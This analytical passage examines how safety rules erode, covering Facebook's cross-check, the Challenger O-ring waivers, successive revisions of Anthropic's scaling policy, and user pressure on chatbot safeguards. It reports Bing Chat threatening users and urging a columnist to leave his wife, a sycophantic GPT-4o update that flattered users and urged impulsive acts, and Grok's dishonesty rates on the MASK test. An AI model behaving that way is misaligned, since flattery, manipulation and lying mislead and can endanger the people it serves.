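Facebook's cross-check programme shows how a sensible exemption can spread. Facebook's owner, Meta, told reviewers that it made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. At 99% accuracy, that would mean about a million mistakes a day. Wrongly deleting a post by a president or a famous athlete is especially embarrassing, so Meta kept lists of accounts whose posts got extra human review before removal.

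In 2021 Jeff Horwitz reported in The Wall Street Journal, from internal documents, that most Facebook employees could add accounts to cross-check, a programme that exempted users from the company's rules. A 2019 audit had found at least 45 teams involved in exempting accounts, and by 2020 the programme covered at least 5.8 million users. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly has a 'secret elite' of users who can violate its rules*, the Journal found that most of the content cross-check flagged was never reviewed later, and an internal review called the arrangement a "breach of trust".

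Each account added to the list protected Meta from a possible mistake, and the employee who added it bore none of the harm the account might cause. Few people had a reason to remove an account. A list like this can grow without any employee becoming more lenient, because a thousand people applying the same standard every year will keep making it longer if nobody removes any accounts.

The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, published its opinion on the programme in December 2022. It found that Meta had chosen accounts largely for business reasons. Meta had clear criteria for admitting business partners and government leaders, but the path was less clear for journalists and civil society groups. Meta had said in its request to the Board that cross-check helped it manage relationships with its business partners.

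The extra review could become an exemption in practice. Posts from listed accounts stayed visible until Meta reached a decision, which took more than five days on average. By then, many people would have seen a harmful post. Reviewers could also consider context and apply exceptions for listed accounts, which was much less likely to happen for ordinary users. Two people could therefore publish the same words under the same written rules and get different results.

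The Board couldn't tell whether cross-check made decisions more accurate, because Meta didn't show that it tracked this, and that is also the main limit on the case as evidence. The programme had become enormous by 2020, but the size of the list doesn't show how quickly it grew or how much harm the exempt accounts did. The Board's 32 recommendations included public criteria for joining, published performance figures, and hiding the most serious violations during review. It also wanted commercially important users to lose their protection if they broke the rules often.

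Meta had already started to tighten the programme. It said in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that it had reduced the number of employees who could add accounts, set criteria for additions, and introduced removals and yearly reviews. The Oversight Board later reported that Meta had cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half and cleared the backlog of posts waiting for review. An exemption list can therefore be cut back, but much of the change here came after a leak and outside scrutiny.

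### The waivers before Challenger

The waivers that NASA granted before it lost the space shuttle Challenger are probably the best-known example of departures from rules that grew. Each shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, one a backup for the other, sealed each joint between segments. Hot gas wasn't supposed to damage either ring, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had eaten into one.

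They investigated, estimated how much damage a ring could take and still seal the joint, and decided it was safe to keep flying. More damage followed on later flights. In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, hot gas got past a primary ring. On a flight that April, a primary ring failed to seal and gas damaged the backup behind it.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded in July 1985 with a launch constraint, which formally blocks flights until someone resolves the problem or waives the constraint. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. The presidential commission on the accident found that more senior managers with authority over the launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. In terms of the escape-clause models, almost nothing deterred an override, since Mulloy could set aside the rule he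 had imposed without telling those above him.

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the booster joints colder than 53°F, their temperature at a launch in January 1985. NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. Challenger launched the next morning, 28 January 1986, at about 36°F. A joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

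For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records and interviewed the people involved. She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, including those that allowed waivers, but that their idea of an acceptable booster joint had changed. Her book rejects the popular explanation that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

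Vaughan describes a cycle in which engineers saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, studied it, and decided that the risk was acceptable. A successful flight then seemed to confirm their decision. When somewhat worse damage appeared, they compared it with damage they had already accepted, and the cycle began again. She called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people inside an organisation come to see something as normal that an outsider, or anyone applying the original standards, would see as a warning. The Fed's base drift in its money targets had the same flaw of using past deviations as the new baseline.

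Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, had criticised the engineers' reasoning in an appendix to its 1986 report. NASA officials spoke of a safety factor of three because gas had burned only a third of the way through a ring. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to burn, so the damage showed that something was wrong with the joint and couldn't be used to measure its safety.

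The successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they may have seemed. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used data from before the accident to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more for a launch at 31°F, and about 2% or more at 60°F. With a 2% risk on every flight, the chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's without a disaster would still have been 62% (0.98^24).

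Some critics think Vaughan's account blames managers too little. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents*, argued that her emphasis on culture understated the role of power, since managers under pressure to launch overruled engineers who objected. There is good evidence for this. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a July 1985 memo that a joint failure could cost lives, and he was among those who argued against the launch, so the danger had not become normal to everyone. Vaughan's cycle probably explains why people accepted the risk for years better than it explains the evening before the launch, when the engineers recommended a delay and their managers overruled them.

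Another problem is that Challenger was chosen because it ended in disaster, so it can show how leniency may grow but not how often this happens. Many organisations accept small departures from a design for decades without an accident, and sometimes they are right to do so because the original limit was too cautious. Investigators of the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found that NASA had likewise grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle. This adds some support, but both cases come from the same agency.

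Mulloy's constraint also had no date after which flights had to stop, so a waiver could be repeated for as long as someone was willing to sign it. Aviation and nuclear regulators, by contrast, often set time limits on exceptions.

### Overrides that improved decisions

Other organisations have done better by letting staff depart from a rule or a computer's recommendation. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 sales forecasts with actual sales at four companies. Software made each initial forecast, and planners could change it. At three of the four companies, their changes made the forecasts more accurate on average.

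Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often did damage. A planner who makes a large change probably has a specific reason, such as a promotion that isn't in the software's data, while small changes may be little more than tinkering. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests wishful thinking. An engineer who slightly loosens a classifier, as customers and colleagues hope, is making a change that resembles both of the less successful kinds.

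People can also catch a faulty tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who decided which calls to a child-abuse hotline needed investigation. A software fault had made some of the risk scores they saw wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even where overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. A strict rule to follow the score would have turned the software's errors into decisions about families. However, the study measured errors against the scores the tool should have displayed, which is easier than finding out what was best for each child.

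Judgment may be more useful in skilled work than in the jobs in the hiring study. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which managers' discretion over performance reviews was valuable in a skilled profession, and other research in which expert reviewers spotted promising scientific proposals better than CVs and similar measures could. They add that recruiters in their own study rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from mistakes. Someone who reviews exemptions for biologists may have a great deal of knowledge that a classifier lacks, but will also have little chance to learn from mistakes if nobody tells them how those biologists later used the model.

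*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked, and were less likely to overreact to striking recent events.

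An average across all of these judges would not show which ones are worth trusting. A ban on overrides would stop many bad decisions, but it would also waste the knowledge of the best judges. Courts can identify them because they keep records of what defendants do after release. An AI developer would need similar records of what happened after each exemption or loosening to tell which staff should be allowed to override its rules.

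## How AI developers have rewritten their safety frameworks

AI developers publish their safety frameworks but very little about the exemptions they grant. A company that finds its own rule inconvenient can rewrite it instead of making an exception, and Anthropic has published the fullest record of doing so. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version since September 2023 and ends with a changelog that gives reasons for most of the changes.

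In this section, a change is looser if the new text allows something the old text ruled out or requires less protection, and tighter if it adds a duty or a new trigger for protection. These labels describe a company's promises, since a company can weaken a promise about future models without letting through any more harmful use today.

### Nine versions of one policy

| Version | Change | Direction |
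|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests every six months, not every three | Looser |
| 2.0 | A model that can copy itself and survive unaided triggers more tests, not automatically stronger protection | Looser |
| 2.0 | No duty to stop outsiders from copying weaker models by training on their answers | Looser |
| 2.0 | Wider escape clause | Looser |
| 2.0 | Staff argue that a model is far from dangerous, instead of running tests fixed in advance | Mixed |
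| 2.0 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Tighter |
| 2.0 | Written reports on capabilities and safeguards, with more internal criticism and outside advice | Tighter |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for models that help state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| 2.1 | No duty to define the next level's tests ahead of time | Looser |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard excludes more insiders | Looser |
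| 3.0 (February 2026) | No commitment to pause | Looser |
| 3.0 | Security against states becomes a recommendation | Looser |
| 3.0 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | Tighter |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | "Double the rate of progress" refers to AI, not to researchers' productivity | Clarifying |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
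| 3.3 (May 2026) | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI research threshold isn't met if AI merely offsets a slowdown | Clarifying |
| 3.4 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 staff, not to everyone with ordinary clearance | Looser |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something | Tighter |

Nine of these changes loosen Anthropic's framework and six tighten it. The count is crude, since dropping the commitment to pause matters far more than a rule about redactions. Most of the tightening changes concern what Anthropic must write down or show to others, while nearly all the loosening ones concern what it must do and when. In both clarifications, Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach.

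Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, and version 3.4 was still the current one.

The changelog is an incomplete guide to the changes. A version 2.0 entry that begins with "Clarified" also records that Anthropic removed a security commitment. The wider escape clause doesn't appear among that version's "most notable changes". Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its small revisions, but lists none for 2.0 or 3.0, which changed the most. A comparison would be hard to read for a complete rewrite like 3.0, but readers also most need help with changes that large.

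### Changes made as the rules began to bind

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a full round of capability tests every three months. When the company reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that its latest round had finished three days late. The extra days had let staff improve the tests, and the company judged that the delay posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval to six months.

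Anthropic said it lengthened the interval between tests because the short one pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. That is sensible, since a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability, and a large enough jump in a model's effective computing power would still trigger a new round of tests. Anthropic had missed a deadline by three days, but that alone explains little of a three-month extension.

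The same review found three other shortfalls. Staff had replaced some of the tests named in the policy with ones they thought better. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic responded to the missing techniques by tracking them, but it dealt with the other two shortfalls by changing the policy's text, as it had with the deadline. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

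This resembles the shuttle programme's habit of turning each departure into the new standard, but Anthropic published its shortfalls and its reasons, so readers can disagree with it. They might accept that nobody could yet estimate a sixfold margin reliably and still think that the deadline should have stayed at three months.

Version 2.2 changed a rule even closer to the time it would apply. It took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are for models that might help someone with basic training make a chemical or biological weapon. The ASL-3 security standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state, so the standard no longer required Anthropic to stop a skilled employee from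 stealing a model.

Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick to defeat the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. This may well be right, but it doesn't rest on any new discovery, so Anthropic could have argued the same in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, acknowledged that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and thought that stopping them was unrealistic in the time available. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic narrowed the standard because the standard was wrong or because the company was about to miss it.

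### How the escape clause widened

Since its first version, Anthropic's policy has let the company set aside its limits because of someone else's behaviour. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how this clause expanded. Version 1.0 allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Version 2.0 allowed it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised that in such a case it would press the US government to regulate.

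The difference is large because few people expect to see a global catastrophe in the making more than once, while a rival with weaker safeguards is ordinary in a competitive industry. In economic models of escape clauses, this is like lowering the shock needed to justify an override from a once-in-a-century crisis to a single bad economic quarter.

When METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, it also suggested an escape clause, but a developer that used the clause would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. This requirement was meant to discourage companies from using the clause unless they had no better choice.

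There is no sign that Anthropic used its clause. It rewrote the policy instead, and says that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones rush ahead, has not yet arisen. There is a case for changing a rule before the pressure arrives. McCallum's test for a legitimate revision was that the new rule should give no special weight to conditions at the time, and a company can meet this test more easily before a crisis than during one. But an early change also means the company never has to declare that its work is unsafe.

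### The end of the commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless protective measures kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean Anthropic would pause if its protections fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise.

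Anthropic kept its existing protections and still promises to maintain ASL-3 or something stronger, whatever its rivals do, but it changed its promise about more dangerous models. The old policy would have required security good enough to stop a state from stealing them. Anthropic now includes this in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following on its own.

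Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If everyone knew exactly what rivals were doing, the two arrangements might result in the same protections. But Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions are met, and a company in doubt is likely to keep the protections it started with.

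Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model reached that threshold, the company would have had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 assessment, version 3.0 also replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped this requirement.

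Anthropic took on new duties in return. It must now publish a risk report every three to six months that covers its most capable internal models as well as its public ones and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the oversight trust must approve the report. It must also publish safety goals, which it calls ambitious but achievable, and grade itself on them.

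### Karnofsky's defence of the rewrite

Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and accepted much of the responsibility for the change in approach. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a stake in the company's success. His argument deserves attention mainly as an insider's account of the effects of a strict promise.

Anthropic had based its promises on which protections would make the risk low, without first asking whether anyone could build them in time. Its leaders thought their models might well cross the next danger thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to secure a model against the most capable states in that time without stopping development or slowing it so much that the effect would be similar. He didn't think it would be worth it for Anthropic to stop on its own, because rivals would carry on and governments probably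 wouldn't find the evidence of danger convincing enough to stop them.

He pointed to Anthropic's experience with its ASL-3 protections. The company switched them on because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its model helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer can spend a long time unable to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous. A rule that requires a pause as soon as the company can no longer show that its model is safe would therefore take effect long before outsiders agreed that a pause was necessary.

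Rigid promises also directed effort towards measures that may not have been the best. To meet the security standard, staff worked hard to limit how quickly data could leave the company's systems, which makes a very large model slow to steal. Karnofsky thought this was a fairly good bet, but worried it had distracted them from duller fixes that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

The promise to resist jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards, worked better. Keeping it required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky believed Anthropic would not have achieved the same robustness without a public commitment. Even so, he wasn't sure the result was worth the effort. He concluded that a promise leads to useful work when it is difficult but achievable, but distorts the work when nobody knows how to keep it.

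This part of his case has some later support. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, almost three months early, although it had started with only "moderate confidence". Missing the date carried no penalty. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and the early finish may mean that the target was too easy.

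### When a strict rule distorts the test

If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have required it to slow down or stop. Karnofsky's most important claim is that he therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the protections were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he disliked working under that pressure.

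A hypothetical example shows how this can happen without dishonesty. Evaluators have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold without being certain. Missing a real crossing does the company 1 unit of harm. If a crossing leads only to a public report, a false alarm also does 1 unit of harm, so the evaluators should declare a crossing whenever they think it more likely than not. If a crossing leads to a pause, a false alarm does 9 units of harm, so they should wait until they are 90% sure. For three models with a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of having crossed, the reporting rule takes effect for all three, but the pause rule takes effect only for the third.

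A strict rule can therefore protect people less than a mild one. It removes developers' discretion over how to respond, but they then exercise that discretion in how they measure, which outsiders will find harder to see. The Federal Reserve had similar discretion in choosing among price indices.

But the example depends on who runs the tests. An outside body that lost nothing from a false alarm would have no reason to wait for 90% certainty, and the strict rule would still work. Karnofsky's evidence therefore supports independent testing at least as well as it supports milder consequences. Version 3.0 goes only a short way toward independent testing, since it requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted important parts of the report. Karnofsky defended requiring review so late by arguing that few organisations had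 both the expertise and the independence to do it.

Anthropic has since declared that it has met that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company based this decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about where the company's research is heading, not about a single model.

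A similar finding under the old policy would have required security that Karnofsky thought impossible to build in time, whereas the new policy mostly requires more review and reporting. Anthropic may have found the admission easier to make because the consequences were milder, as Karnofsky's argument predicts. But the evidence may also have become too strong to explain away, and a company that is selling shares has legal reasons to be frank with investors.

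Arguments over definitions continued after the consequences became lighter. Anthropic has revised the wording of this threshold twice since version 3.0. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut AI progress to 40% of its usual pace, but AI systems that do research bring it back to 100%. Those systems have made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Version 3.4 clarifies that this doesn't meet the threshold, because the overall pace hasn't risen above its usual level. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

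### Can a promise bind if its author can change it?

Critics of the rewrite replied that a promise the company can amend at will is only a statement of its current intentions, not a commitment. Some said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky agreed that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression, but noted that the policy had always allowed revisions and said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

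He also denied that changing the policy was easy, since he had started pushing for the new version in February 2025 and it took a year. Needing a year of internal argument makes it hard to change the policy rashly during a rival's launch, but it protects much less against competition that lasts for many years.

Karnofsky wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that weakening a promise is bad. But Kydland and Prescott described a policymaker who gets worse results by judging each decision on its merits, so a commitment is useful only if it still holds when breaking it looks sensible.

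Time inconsistency is a reason to keep a rule only if the rule was good to begin with, so it doesn't settle the dispute in the critics' favour. Karnofsky and the critics disagreed about whether the 2023 promise was a good plan when Anthropic made it. Karnofsky thought the promises had been a mistake from the start, and said he would have pushed for far less ambitious ones if he had known how people would react to changes. The critics thought the willingness to pause was the main reason to have such a policy.

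Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and ended with a more positive one. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas Anthropic probably won't draw it by publishing a risk report in which it admits the risk is high and defends the release anyway. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow.

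They valued the new reports but cautioned that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They also suggested promises that would have been little burden, such as minimum staffing for safety work, or board approval before the release of models above a certain capability. Anthropic's explanation, fear of falling behind, may justify refusing to pause alone, but it does not explain why the company didn't promise a minimum number of safety staff.

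Version 3.2, one of the smaller revisions that followed, gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the oversight body that Anthropic's board consults about changes to the policy. The trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. This is one of the few changes in this history that give somebody outside management a power to use against management's wishes.

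Before version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic had to share the complete risk reports with every employee who had ordinary clearance. Now it has to share them with at least 200 people and can give the others a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information, which are plausible reasons. However, the policy relies partly on employees to notice if the public version of a report leaves out something important, and fewer of them can now compare the two.

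### Disputes at OpenAI, Google and xAI

A company can also loosen a framework in practice without publishing a new version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has changed less often than Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's April 2025 version added the clause about rivals, which resembles Anthropic's escape clause from six months earlier but has more conditions. The best-known dispute about the framework was about a different passage.

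In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards at that level against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and accused the company of leaving them out. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model can also work independently for long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had shown that ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

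OpenAI's reading may be what was originally meant. But OpenAI both wrote the ambiguous sentence and interpreted it, at a time when the stricter reading would have delayed a product. Comparing versions of the framework would not have revealed any change.

The disputes over Google's safety reporting have been about what counts as a release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report until weeks later, explaining that the March version was experimental. In February 2026, critics complained that Google had upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer, without publishing new safety results. A promise to report on each new model doesn't clearly cover this case, because Deep Think could be a new model or a new way of running an old one. The distinction matters little to users if the upgrade lets them do things they couldn't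 do before.

xAI, the maker of Grok, chose a number, which leaves less room for interpretation. Its 2025 framework requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. xAI reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, so both models complied. Like any cap, this one lets the company use up all the room beneath it, but the public can see how much is left. The weakness is the level of the cap, since few people would call a model honest if it lied in 49% of such tests.

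These disputes don't show how often companies keep their promises overall. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) tried to measure this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards, using only what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was about half. On the promise to protect models from theft, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

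A company that scored zero may still have defences that it kept private because describing them could help a thief. The study measures public evidence of what companies did more than what they actually did. It also looked at the companies at one point in time, so it can't show whether they had become less careful since making the promises.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, although it had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. The company wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. *Anthropic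 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead.

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether the company might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another answered that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. That is some reassurance that Anthropic didn't lie outright, but less reassurance against a real delay in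 which it gave up little because the timing was convenient.

Anthropic can also point to other cases of restraint. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported Amodei's claim in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese state control. That month, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credited the company with bold decisions at substantial cost but found others deeply disappointing. His *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), written after the November essay, added that circumstances had sometimes forced Anthropic to act as it did, in ways that weren't obvious.

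The policy probably didn't require the delay. It requires Anthropic to hold back a highly capable model if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Amodei's remark that rivals are only a few months behind suggests that this condition wasn't met. Version 3.1 had only confirmed that the company could still pause whenever it thought it should.

So a company with discretion can tighten its safeguards as well as loosen them, and may restrain itself without having promised to. McCallum and Blinder made the same point about central bankers. But Anthropic is just as free to resume, and six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause the old policy implied. Amodei still calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

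### Time inconsistency, competition or learning?

If a company loosened its safety framework because it learned something, it should be able to name evidence that would have changed its original decision. If it did so because of competition, it should be willing to keep the stricter promise once its rivals are bound by it too. If nothing has changed except that the rule has started to hurt the company, time inconsistency is the most likely explanation.

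| Change | Best explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Test interval doubled (2.0) | Learning | Anthropic had just missed the old deadline |
| Escape clause widened (2.0) | Competition | No rival had yet forced the issue |
| Insiders excluded (2.2) | Time inconsistency | The original standard may have been a drafting error |
| Commitment to pause dropped (3.0) | Competition and learning | The rule was also about to become very expensive |
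| New powers for the trust (3.2) | Learning | Anthropic may have wanted to regain trust after 3.0 |
| Fewer readers of full reports (3.4) | Learning | It also reduces internal scrutiny |
| Training delayed (November 2026) | None fits well | The timing may have been convenient |

The case for time inconsistency is strongest for version 2.2, because Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it was about to apply and cited no new evidence. But the exclusion may have been a sensible reading of the threat that Anthropic should have written down at the start.

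Version 3.0 is harder to classify, partly because its defenders give different reasons for the change. Anthropic says a "collective action problem" drove it, and its conditional promises to match rivals that can show strong protections fit that explanation. However, these promises require fairly little of the company as long as no rival can show such protections. Karnofsky put more weight on design flaws and doubted that the industry faces a prisoner's dilemma, because some competitors would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a reason to stop.

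The remedy depends on this difference. In the race between two developers described earlier, both would be better off if both stayed strict, so an agreement could help. If one of them prefers to race even if everyone else would stop, it has no reason to sign, and only a law could hold it back. In either case, the changes don't look much like erosion. Anthropic made the biggest one in a single step and explained it at length, and objectors could see what they were losing.

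The delay is hard to reconcile with any of the three explanations. Anthropic cited no incident, no rival had agreed to wait, and the decision made its policy stricter in practice when it could have done nothing. Amodei offered another motive, saying the company's voluntary steps showed that it believed in the principles he wanted Congress to turn into law. A developer in a race gains from a law that also binds its rivals, so it may be reasonable to accept a six-week delay to make the request for such a law believable.

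## How safeguards on released models changed under user pressure

Safety frameworks describe the protection a developer promises in general, but users mostly notice the particular filter or cap that stops them. The public record of nine episodes from 2023 to 2026 is detailed enough to ask the three questions about loosening: did protection fall, did the developer have new evidence, and would the people in charge have approved the whole change at once?

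### Microsoft's caps on Bing Chat

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on an OpenAI model, to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Within days people were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In the best-known one, it told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had noticed that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or lead it to respond in a tone its designers hadn't intended. On 17 February it limited each user to five questions per conversation and 50 per day.

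Users who liked long conversations then complained about the cap. Four days later Microsoft's Bing team raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day. It acknowledged on its blog that many people wanted longer chats back and said it intended to restore them. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, replied to users on Twitter with news of coming increases. By mid-March the limits were 15 and 150, and in June they reached 30 and 300. The public record shows who announced the increases, but not whether Parakhin, a committee or the engineers chose the numbers.

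This looks a lot like erosion. Microsoft probably would not have approved 30 turns on the day it imposed the cap of five, but a series of modest increases raised the cap to 30 in under four months. That was well past the 15 questions at which the company had first seen trouble.

But Microsoft had said from the first increase that it planned to keep raising the cap on conversation length. It was also changing the product, letting users choose between more precise and more creative styles and continuing to adjust the model. Thirty turns with a steadier model may be no riskier than five with the original. Raising the cap in small steps let staff see the effects of each increase before the next, which is roughly the approach that Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of speed limits supports. Trial and error suited this case because most of the harm was embarrassment or distress, and Microsoft could lower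 the cap again overnight. The announcements included no figures on how often longer conversations went wrong, so outsiders can judge only by the caps.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, overruling its own testers because of user approval. The new version had done well in automated tests, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to prefer it. Some of the expert testers who try out each model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results.

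The new version praised bad ideas and, by OpenAI's account, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Users mocked it, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In a review published on 2 May, the company said that launching it had been the wrong decision. The company wrote as "we" throughout, so the review doesn't show whether one executive or a group made that decision.

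The review before release failed as a safeguard in this case. Users also exerted pressure in an unusual way, without having to complain. OpenAI had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and it concluded that these ratings had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. Training on such ratings passes users' wishes directly into the model, with no staff member in between who might refuse.

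OpenAI also found that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone and may have caused the problem only in combination. Safeguards can erode in the same way over many releases. Unlike most erosion, this was easy to spot, because hundreds of millions of people saw the result at once and many found it ridiculous.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when trials with users look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. This promise limits the discretion that OpenAI had just misused. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users who were attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by its count, only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

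### The self-harm rules in the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. He had talked to ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and in October they amended their complaint to allege that the company had loosened its rules on self-harm twice before he died.

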